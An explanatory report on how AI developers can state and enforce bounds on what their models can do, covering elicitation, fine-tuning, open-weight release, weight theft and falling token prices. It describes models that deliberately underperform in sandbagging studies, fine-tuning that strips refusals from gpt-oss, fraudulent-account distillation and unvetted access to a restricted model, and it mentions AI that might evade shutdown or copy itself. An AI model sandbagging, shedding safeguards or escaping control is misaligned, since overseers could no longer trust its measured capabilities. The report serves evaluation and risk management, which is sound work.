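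The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the difference was 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds, so counting those runs as failures probably understates their advantage. But if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions, excluding the runs overstates that advantage. The simple loop also used a different web tool, which may account for some of the difference. Even 14 points would be enough to move a model across a threshold.

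METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear gain from using specialised scaffolds. It compared METR's usual general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than the general-purpose scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer one in 14.5%. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but the preliminary result barely changed.

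*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* takes the opposite view, attributing much of the recent improvement in practical coding ability to Claude Code and Codex. It criticises METR for not testing models inside these products, although METR had tested models in both. The two views may differ because METR's agents work alone, whereas people using these products usually correct the agent as it goes. METR's result therefore can't be used to set a bound for attackers who supervise their agents.

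### Using fine-tuning to find hidden ability

Sometimes a model can do a task, but none of the evaluator's prompts bring the ability out. To test whether fine-tuning would reveal such a hidden ability, researchers need a model known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

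On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, performance rose above that model's level but stayed below the full level, however many examples the researchers used. When the researchers had only poor examples but could tell good answers from bad ones, they could still recover most of the performance with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, as long as the examples were not too poor.

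*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team prepared five versions of the open-weights model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

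The second team detected underperformance poorly, but training removed it very effectively. One correct example from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. Harmless models sometimes improved too, which is partly why the team could not distinguish them from the underperforming ones. This confusion matters less for a capability bound. If the declared envelope permits fine-tuning, the developer needs the highest score, whether training revealed an old ability or taught a new one. If it does not, the higher score is a cautious estimate of what prompting could achieve.

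However, evaluators may not have a correct example of the dangerous task. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on one group of problems also unlocked others, even some with a different password. Taylor and colleagues found that examples from other tasks did not work on their models, which were designed to resist detection. An evaluator with only harmless substitutes for a dangerous task should therefore be less confident that fine-tuning has brought out all of a model's capabilities.

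Both groups warn against relying too much on these results, and Taylor and colleagues note that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that a method may succeed on an easily unlocked model only because the lock is weak, and presents test models that better resist both prompting and training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an alternative to fine-tuning that uses about 40 pairs of recordings of a model's internal activity, one honest and one underperforming in each pair. An evaluator who does not know how to make a model perform honestly might not be able to collect such pairs.

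Fine-tuning also can't replace testing with better tools. Greenblatt and colleagues say that fine-tuning doesn't help estimate the gains from tools, scaffolds or a very large training run that teaches new skills.

### Is the elicitation gap shrinking?

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance that ordinary testing gets from a model and the best that anyone could get from it. This gap has probably shrunk, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with tools. The models learn to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes, much of which scaffold builders used to supply.

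Results on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, fit that explanation. Starace cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, of 33% with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with much more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the lead of the best outside scaffolds over a minimal one peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and had since begun to shrink. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a deliberately minimal scaffold now reaches about 74% on a checked version of the benchmark. It offers the hypothesis that a few basic parts, such as a command line and a way to edit files, provide most of the benefit.

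The UK AI Security Institute cautions that scores may be converging because they are near the benchmark's maximum, or because developers have not yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points on the harder tasks, but among Anthropic's models the strongest gained the most from a structured scaffold. However, all five models ran with reasoning turned off. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already plans in its reasoning, so the gap may be smaller for models in normal use.

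The gap between a model's ordinary performance and what a determined user could get by fine-tuning it has probably narrowed for programming and similar work, where developers have trained models heavily and can check the results automatically. We have much less reason to expect this for tasks with no clear measure of success. Developers also have no commercial reason to train a model to be good at making weapons, and they usually train it to refuse. The gap could be much larger on such tasks, and a SWE-bench result can't settle whether it is. One rough precaution is to assume that the model could do as well on the dangerous task as on tasks of similar difficulty that it was trained for, although it is hard to judge which tasks are similar.

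### Why the limits have to be tested together

Tools, training and compute affect one another, so a developer can't measure the effect of each separately and add the results. The results from Project Naptime show this. In the table, "basic" means the original one-step prompt and "tools" means the new scaffold. The figures for the memory-corruption tests come from a corrected version that removes an unintended shortcut and includes crash detection in both set-ups.

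| Tests and model | Basic, 1 attempt | Tools, 1 attempt | Basic, 20 attempts | Tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 71% | 20% | 100% |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 40% | 2% | 99% |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 4% | 19% | 21% |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro originally scored 1%. Tools alone added 39 points, and extra attempts alone added 1. With both, the model scored 99%, far above the 41% predicted by adding the two gains. Extra attempts barely helped under the basic prompt because the model was guessing at an answer it couldn't work out, but with tools, each attempt had a real chance of success.

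GPT-3.5 Turbo gained little from the same tools. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model benefits only if it chains several tool calls together correctly, which smaller models could not do reliably. The original prompt also did not tell the models that they had to exploit a flaw. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as much as 72% with 20 attempts. A developer who tested only the weaker models, or left out that sentence, could have concluded that the tools were harmless.

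Further training can also change how much a model gains from extra tokens. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it assumes is much the same model with reasoning training added. The training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally to the compute-equivalent gain, so if the total was tenfold, each contributed a factor of about three. The longer reasoning used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, and the training had prepared the model to use them. A nearly flat capability curve measured before such training therefore doesn't rule out larger gains from extra tokens afterward.

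Companies can also train a model inside the scaffold they sell with it. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this may help explain why Claude models do so well in Claude Code, though they cannot confirm it from their data. If they are right, an outside evaluator who uses a general-purpose scaffold may underestimate the model, and a user who combines a leaked scaffold with a different model may gain less than expected.

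Three scaffolds, two versions of the weights and three token budgets make 18 combinations to test, and varying the prompt or the number of attempts adds more. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running a model in several scaffolds and taking the best result to find its maximum capability. A developer with limited money should probably start with the strongest combination the stated limits allow, because testing a good scaffold only with a small token budget, and a large budget only with a simple scaffold, can miss a success that needs both the good scaffold and the large budget.

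## Can anyone hold users to the stated limits?

A developer can test the strongest combination of compute, tools, fine-tuning and time that its limits allow and still publish a misleading bound, because users may exceed those limits. A company that hosts its model can enforce most of them, though imperfectly, but if it publishes the weights it can enforce none and has to base the bound on what outsiders could plausibly do. The same is true if someone steals the weights, though the developer may not know about the theft.

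### What a host can control

A host can count, record or refuse every request to its model. The table lists common ways to enforce each limit and how they fail.

| Limit | How a host can enforce it | How enforcement can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Caps on requests and spending for each account | One actor uses many accounts |
| Tools | Choosing the tools in its own products | Programmers connect the model to tools of their own |
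| Fine-tuning | Refusing it, or screening the training data | Users disguise harmful data as harmless |
| Who has access | Identity checks and vetting | People lie, or approved users let others in |
| Validity period | Changing or withdrawing the model | Users keep whatever they have already obtained |

A cap on each account limits an actor's total compute only if the developer can tell which accounts belong to the same actor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

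An attacker with a few dozen accounts could exceed a bound that assumes one account per person. Suppose a developer caps each account at 10 million tokens, enough for one attempt at some task, and the model succeeds in 5% of attempts. Someone with 50 accounts has 500 million tokens, enough for 50 attempts, and about a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The developer should therefore state the bound per actor and allow for accounts it fails to link to the same actor.

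Fine-tuning is easier to limit because a host can choose not to offer it. A forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice that OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and can use the resulting models until OpenAI retires the base models. Hosts that keep offering fine-tuning have to screen the data, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem.

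### Limiting access to vetted users

Some developers now give their most capable hacking models only to people they have vetted. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk before granting access. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers only defensive help, but with trusted access it writes a demonstration exploit. A more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, goes to a smaller group with stricter verification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*. Anyone stating a bound on what "GPT-5.5 users" can do would have to specify which of these groups it covers.

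Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, offering the model only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. It committed $100 million in usage credits to them and some other users. At the launch price of $125 per million output tokens, the credits would buy 800 billion output tokens if spent on nothing else. Those with access therefore faced hardly any limit on how much they could use the model.

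According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is on general release, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. The ability is in the weights, so any claim that the public can't use Fable 5.2 for a serious attack depends on the safeguards and the vetting.

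Vetting can fail quickly. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview in the month of its release. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. A bound stated for "vetted organisations" should also cover their staff, contractors and suppliers.

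The group had access to a running model, which is much less serious than having a copy of the weights. Anthropic could still cut off that access once it found how the group got in. It could also withdraw the model entirely. The model's successor, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time in 2026 because of US export controls.

### When anyone can download the weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model it released that August, because downloaded copies keep working whatever OpenAI does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the model is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

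A developer can still attach a licence. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it. TechInformed reports that some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. These commercial terms would do little to stop someone who intends to commit a crime.

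The developer therefore has to base the stated limits on the money, skill, data and time that plausible attackers have, and test with at least as much of each.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a model of similar quality from scratch.

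The team first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on public and internal data, with access to a web browser. Debugging laboratory protocols was its weakest skill, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition exercises with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

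They compared the results with those of three open-weights models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate the answers an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

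Fine-tuning mattered most where the released model refused to answer. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, but after fine-tuning it exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have measured its refusals, which anyone with the weights could remove.

Even so, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. It still did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

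Fine-tuning barely changed hacking scores. The slight gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original model never refused hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use or giving up too soon, which training on a few hundred hacking exercises was unlikely to fix.

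OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning. This is effectively a conditional bound, and a much better one than a test of the released model could support. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published a year later, identifies gpt-oss-120b as the only known leading open-weights model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

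The assumed budget is generous for a criminal group, but it leaves several things out:

- **More pre-training.** OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. An adversary might put such documents back through further pre-training, which Wallace and colleagues list as a possible source of further gains.
- **Better data and scaffolds.** The hacking exercises included no examples of real, previously unknown flaws, and the scaffolds were simple. A specialist might have better material without having more money.
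- **Many attempts.** By fitting a curve, the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 tries at each. They considered that feasible for a well-resourced actor searching open-source code for flaws, but too conspicuous for most attacks on live systems.
- **Other people's work.** The budget belongs to one adversary at one time. In practice, thousands of people can modify a published model and share the results, so a later attacker starts from their improvements.

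Leaving out actors who can train their own models is defensible, because a state or company with that ability would gain little from gpt-oss. It is harder to justify leaving out an actor who could afford ten or twenty times the assumed budget but could not afford to train a new model.

### What governments have measured

Governments have since tested stronger open-weights models, mostly for hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, assessed GLM-5.2 soon after the Chinese company Z.ai published it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability is similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same on short hacking tasks. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly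 tested Kimi K3.

| Test | Budget | Open-weights result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 5 attempts of 2.5 million tokens | GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 | — |
| *The Last Ones*, 32 steps (both institutes) | 100 million tokens per run | GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 | Best US models: 28.5 |
| CTF Archive Diamond, difficult hacking puzzles (CAISI) | 1 million weighted tokens | GLM-5.2: 39% | Mythos Preview: 66% |
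| ExploitBench, flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine (CAISI) | 300 messages per task | GLM-5.2: 21% | Mythos Preview: 57% |

Kimi K3 also completed all 32 steps of *The Last Ones* in one of its ten runs, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an actor who can start afresh each time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 runs. On ExploitBench, by contrast, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so on about half of the 41 flaws.

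The token limits are harder to compare than they look. CAISI counts weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads its history at every step, so its total input can be very large. Suppose it writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million different ones, but rereading brings its total input to 20 million. That comes to 830,000 weighted tokens, just within CAISI's limit of one million, but 20.2 million if every token counts in full. The limit may therefore be less restrictive than it sounds.

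None of these results is an upper bound on what someone with the weights could do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact, and UK AISI did no special elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly. A slight underestimate is plausible for hacking, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals, and training on more hacking exercises helped little in the gpt-oss study. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, and the $36 experiment by Wei and colleagues showed larger gains on an older model. For biology, where models refuse more often, a test without fine-tuning could underestimate capability by much more.

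### Can a published model resist fine-tuning?

If a developer could make its model resist harmful fine-tuning, it could enforce the limit on fine-tuning even after publishing the weights. Researchers have tried to do this by training models to lose dangerous knowledge, or to keep refusing harmful requests after someone alters them.

Papers that introduce defences against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. The defences do worse when other researchers attack them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the best defence withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests, where a step is one update to the weights. Models that resist for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. Testers have also concentrated on fine-tuning, although attackers can remove parts of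 a network or merge it with another model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. Some models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One group filtered its data using less than 1% of the compute needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps, however, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a budget of $1 million would pay for more than 10,000 such attempts. Collecting the right fine-tuning data might be a bigger obstacle than the computing, though nobody has established how much bigger.

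OpenAI had discouraging results with filtering. It cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but after similar training to remove refusals, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not cut this way. Since about half the material remained, this is weak evidence that removing all of it would fail.

Filtering also protects less once a model has tools. A model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers put a relevant textbook or paper in its prompt. Anyone setting a bound on a filtered model therefore has to assume that users can supply reference material. Hacking presents a different problem, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

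A developer could instead release only part of a model and keep the other layers on its own servers. This would give the developer some control over use, but every token would require communication between user and server, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. Another method encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has approved. Existing versions can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many.

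### The case for releasing weights anyway

Open release also has large benefits. Users can run an open-weights model without sending data to its developer, and they can adapt it to their own work. Hospitals and businesses that depend on the model benefit because its developer cannot withdraw it. Some safety research also requires the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when two OpenAI models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics within a week.

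Defenders of open release also argue that the right measure is **marginal risk**, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other technology. Withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally good one. Wallace and colleagues give marginal risk more weight for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer can do so little after release. They found that on most biology tests, another open-weights model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They had not fine-tuned the other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

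This argument is good for a single release but poor for a long series. If ten developers each publish a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have added 20 points. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Developers also still need a capability bound to estimate marginal risk, because they have to know roughly what a model can do after fine-tuning before they can say how much that adds to existing risk.

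Open models also trail closed ones, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws using the better closed models. UK AISI puts the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The estimate depends on the test. Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in overall ability, while UK AISI found that it matched a closed model five months older on short hacking tasks. A lag of a few months is useful to a software company that can issue a patch in days, but much less useful to organisations that take a year to install one.

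Large models are also expensive to run. Stored at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than any ordinary computer has. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model. But publishing the weights lets other companies with spare capacity host the model, so an attacker can rent access without buying any hardware.

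By UK AISI's figures, which use the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. A thousand dollars would buy 21 runs with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. The cost of compute limits extensive fine-tuning and attacks on thousands of targets at once, but it does little to limit a single attack. A developer should assume that almost any serious attacker can afford the budgets in the government tests.

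### When someone steals the weights

A bound on a hosted model usually assumes that the weights won't leak. Anyone who steals them can ignore the developer's limits, as users of an open-weights model can. Sharkey and colleagues treat both theft and open release as ways a system becomes more widely distributed, and recommend that developers of highly capable systems track every copy. They also consider the possibility that a future system might copy itself out of the developer's control.

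If attackers steal the model's weights, they can fine-tune it too, so the test team loses any advantage that fine-tuning gave it. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models, and they think no AI company's security is close to adequate against such states.

A state that steals a model's weights may keep them to itself, in which case amateurs don't gain access as they would if the weights were published. But the state is likely to have skilled staff and plenty of chips, so a test team would struggle to match its abilities.

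A developer can estimate how much this matters. Let h be the chance that someone exceeds the bound through the hosted service during the validity period, s the chance that someone does so if the weights have leaked, and q the chance of a leak. The overall chance is then

(1 − q) × h + q × s

With invented values of 1% for h, 60% for s and 5% for q, the overall chance is about 4%, and three-quarters of it comes from theft. Halving h with better account checks would reduce the total only to about 3.5%, while halving q with better security would reduce it to about 2.5%. Nobody can measure q precisely, but a developer that publishes only the 1% figure in effect assumes that q is zero. It could instead publish two bounds, one for users of the hosted service and one for somebody who has the weights and a stated budget.

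## How long does a stated bound stay valid?

A capability bound can become false even if nobody changes the model's weights. After the developer publishes the bound, the model usually gets cheaper to run. Outsiders also build better scaffolds and tools, find more efficient ways to fine-tune, and release other models that can work alongside it.

In the earlier example, a model was right once in 10,000 attempts, and a checker that accepted one wrong answer in a thousand limited the user to about a 9% chance of success. If another company then releases a checker that accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000, the limit rises to 50%, even though the original model has not changed.

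A better scaffold can have a similar effect. If it does the same work with a tenth of the tokens, a user with 10 million tokens can do what used to take 100 million. Nobody can predict when such a scaffold will appear, but prices have fallen steadily enough for researchers to estimate the rate.

### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. It chose several target scores on each of six benchmarks, found the cheapest model that reached each score at each date, and fitted a trend to the prices. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and using only data from then on raised the median to 200.

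Those figures are prices per token, and a newer model may need more tokens for the same task. Ruiloba Portilla instead estimated the total cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and found a median 73-fold fall per year. The result depends heavily on how the trends are averaged. Giving more weight to the more precise trends produced an average of about 32,000-fold, but this dropped to 27-fold after excluding one score level, where OpenAI's expensive o1 model distorted the trend.

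Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much lower figure of 5 to 10 times per year. They also used the total cost of running a benchmark, with more models and a later period, from April 2024 to late 2025. On difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

### The price of running one model

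All three estimates track the price of a given level of performance, and the cheapest model at that level keeps changing. In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest way to match GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.07 in October 2024, about an 860-fold fall. OpenAI's own price cut for GPT-3, from $60 to $20, accounts for a factor of three. Most of the rest came from newer models, the last of which was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Newer models don't make GPT-3 cheaper to run, so most of the fall is irrelevant to a bound on GPT-3.

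There is much less evidence on the price of a fixed model. Epoch AI's data include a few models whose prices changed after release:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $60 to $20 | November 2021 to September 2022 | 3.0 times |
| Llama 2-13B | $0.35 to $0.22 | December 2023 to April 2024 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 2-7B | $0.20 to $0.13 | December 2023 to April 2024 | 1.5 times |

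At a steady rate, these prices would fall by a factor of three to four each year. That probably overstates the typical rate, because a model whose price stayed the same has no second entry in the data, and developers of closed models often leave the prices of older models unchanged. Prices can also rise, as Gundlach and colleagues observed when cheap hosts stopped offering an old model.

Newer chips also make a fixed model cheaper to run. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* reports that one host, DeepInfra, cut its cost for a large open model from 20 to 10 cents per million tokens by moving to the next generation of NVIDIA chips, though NVIDIA sells those chips and so had a reason to choose a favourable example. Costs also vary among current chips. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* put the cost of running DeepSeek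 V4 Pro at $1.41 to $5.92, depending on the hardware.

Token prices across the market have fallen at a similar or slower pace. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that they halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, so they fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 per year. For a single model, a fall by a factor of two to four per year therefore seems a more reasonable guess than a factor of 50, and a factor of ten would be a cautious assumption.

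### When a limit in money expires

Suppose a developer claims that an attacker who spends $1,000 per attempt will complete a certain attack in no more than 50% of attempts. The model costs $10 per million tokens, so $1,000 buys 100 million tokens, and at that budget the test team succeeded 30% of the time. Assume that each tenfold increase in tokens adds 12 points, and that the price of running the model falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, $1,000 buys a success rate of

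S(t) = 30 + 12 × t × log₁₀(r)

and the bound fails after

t = (50 − 30) / (12 × log₁₀(r)) years

| Yearly fall in price (r) | Points added per year | Time until the bound fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 | 5.5 years |
| 4 times | 7.2 | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 12 | 20 months |
| 50 times | 20.4 | 12 months |

If token prices fall tenfold a year, the success rate is 42% after one year and passes 50% after 20 months. The last row applies only if the developer's claim covers whatever $1,000 can buy from any equally capable model, and if those models gain as much from extra tokens as the developer's model does. Applying Epoch AI's median price fall of 50-fold a year to a bound on a single model would make the bound expire too soon.

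How long the bound lasts also depends on the assumed gain from extra tokens. If prices fall tenfold each year, it would last two and a half years at a gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and 15 months at 16 points. These estimates are rough because they extend a straight line far beyond the tested budget.

If the developer had written "100 million tokens" instead of "$1,000", falling prices could never make the bound false. But after a year those tokens would cost only $100, and an attacker with $1,000 could buy a billion tokens, which the bound wouldn't cover. A limit in money would still apply to that attacker, but the developer would have to forecast prices to know how long the bound will hold. The developer can avoid that forecast by stating the limit in tokens, but the bound then doesn't specify who can afford to exceed it.

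Neither a cap on money nor a cap on tokens accounts for better methods. In this example, a scaffold that did the same work with half the tokens would add about 3.6 points under either cap. The declared envelope would have to exclude new scaffolds or include a margin for them.

A developer could combine the two kinds of limit by deciding how much money the attacker has, estimating how many tokens that money will buy on the last day of the validity period, and testing with that many tokens now. A one-year bound would require a billion tokens per attempt, which cost $10,000 at today's price. A two-year bound would require 10 billion tokens, or $100,000 per attempt, so 20 attempts would cost $2 million. Most developers would have to choose a shorter period or extrapolate.

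### Testing again as conditions change

A developer can treat a long deployment as a series of short ones instead of predicting every change. A deployment is stationary if the model and the conditions around it stay fixed. Real deployments aren't, because users keep finding better methods, but conditions may change little over a few months. For each short period, the developer assumes conditions at least as favourable to attackers as those it expects, has a test team try to exceed the bound under those conditions, and repeats the test when conditions change.

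When researchers publish a better scaffold or fine-tuning method, the test team can use it as soon as a lone attacker can. A team that started out more capable than lone attackers can therefore stay ahead of them.

The bound also has to leave room for score gains between tests. In the example above, a tenfold yearly fall in price adds about one point per month. If the developer tests every six months and needs another month to run the test and act on it, the bound should be at least seven points above the measured score, with more room for new methods. The extra month is realistic, since measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

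This works for a hosted model as long as the weights stay secure, because the developer can respond to a bad result. If a new scaffold pushes the model past the bound, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't respond in these ways, so its original bound would have to cover methods not yet invented, for as long as copies exist. Later tests can still show defenders that the old bound no longer holds.

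### Bounds with a forecast end date

Evaluators have also tried to set an end date in advance. In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and asked what OpenAI might be able to build over the following six months. METR was concerned about AI that could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or that could get the resources to run independently and evade shutdown. The bound covered OpenAI's future models as well as the one tested, so it had to allow for much more than new uses of a fixed model.

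METR first estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for the model's time horizon and for the growth rate of time horizons across OpenAI's models. It extended each trend forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in-house. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

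For April 2026, that level was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too low for either danger. It had also found that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its tests.

The forecast assumed that OpenAI would not make an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or a particularly large increase in computing power. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified, including that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR had been making projections of this kind for only about eight months.

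A model from another company passed the projected level before the end date. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This doesn't refute a forecast about OpenAI's models, but anyone who had treated 13 hours 25 minutes as a limit for the whole industry would probably have been wrong within four months.

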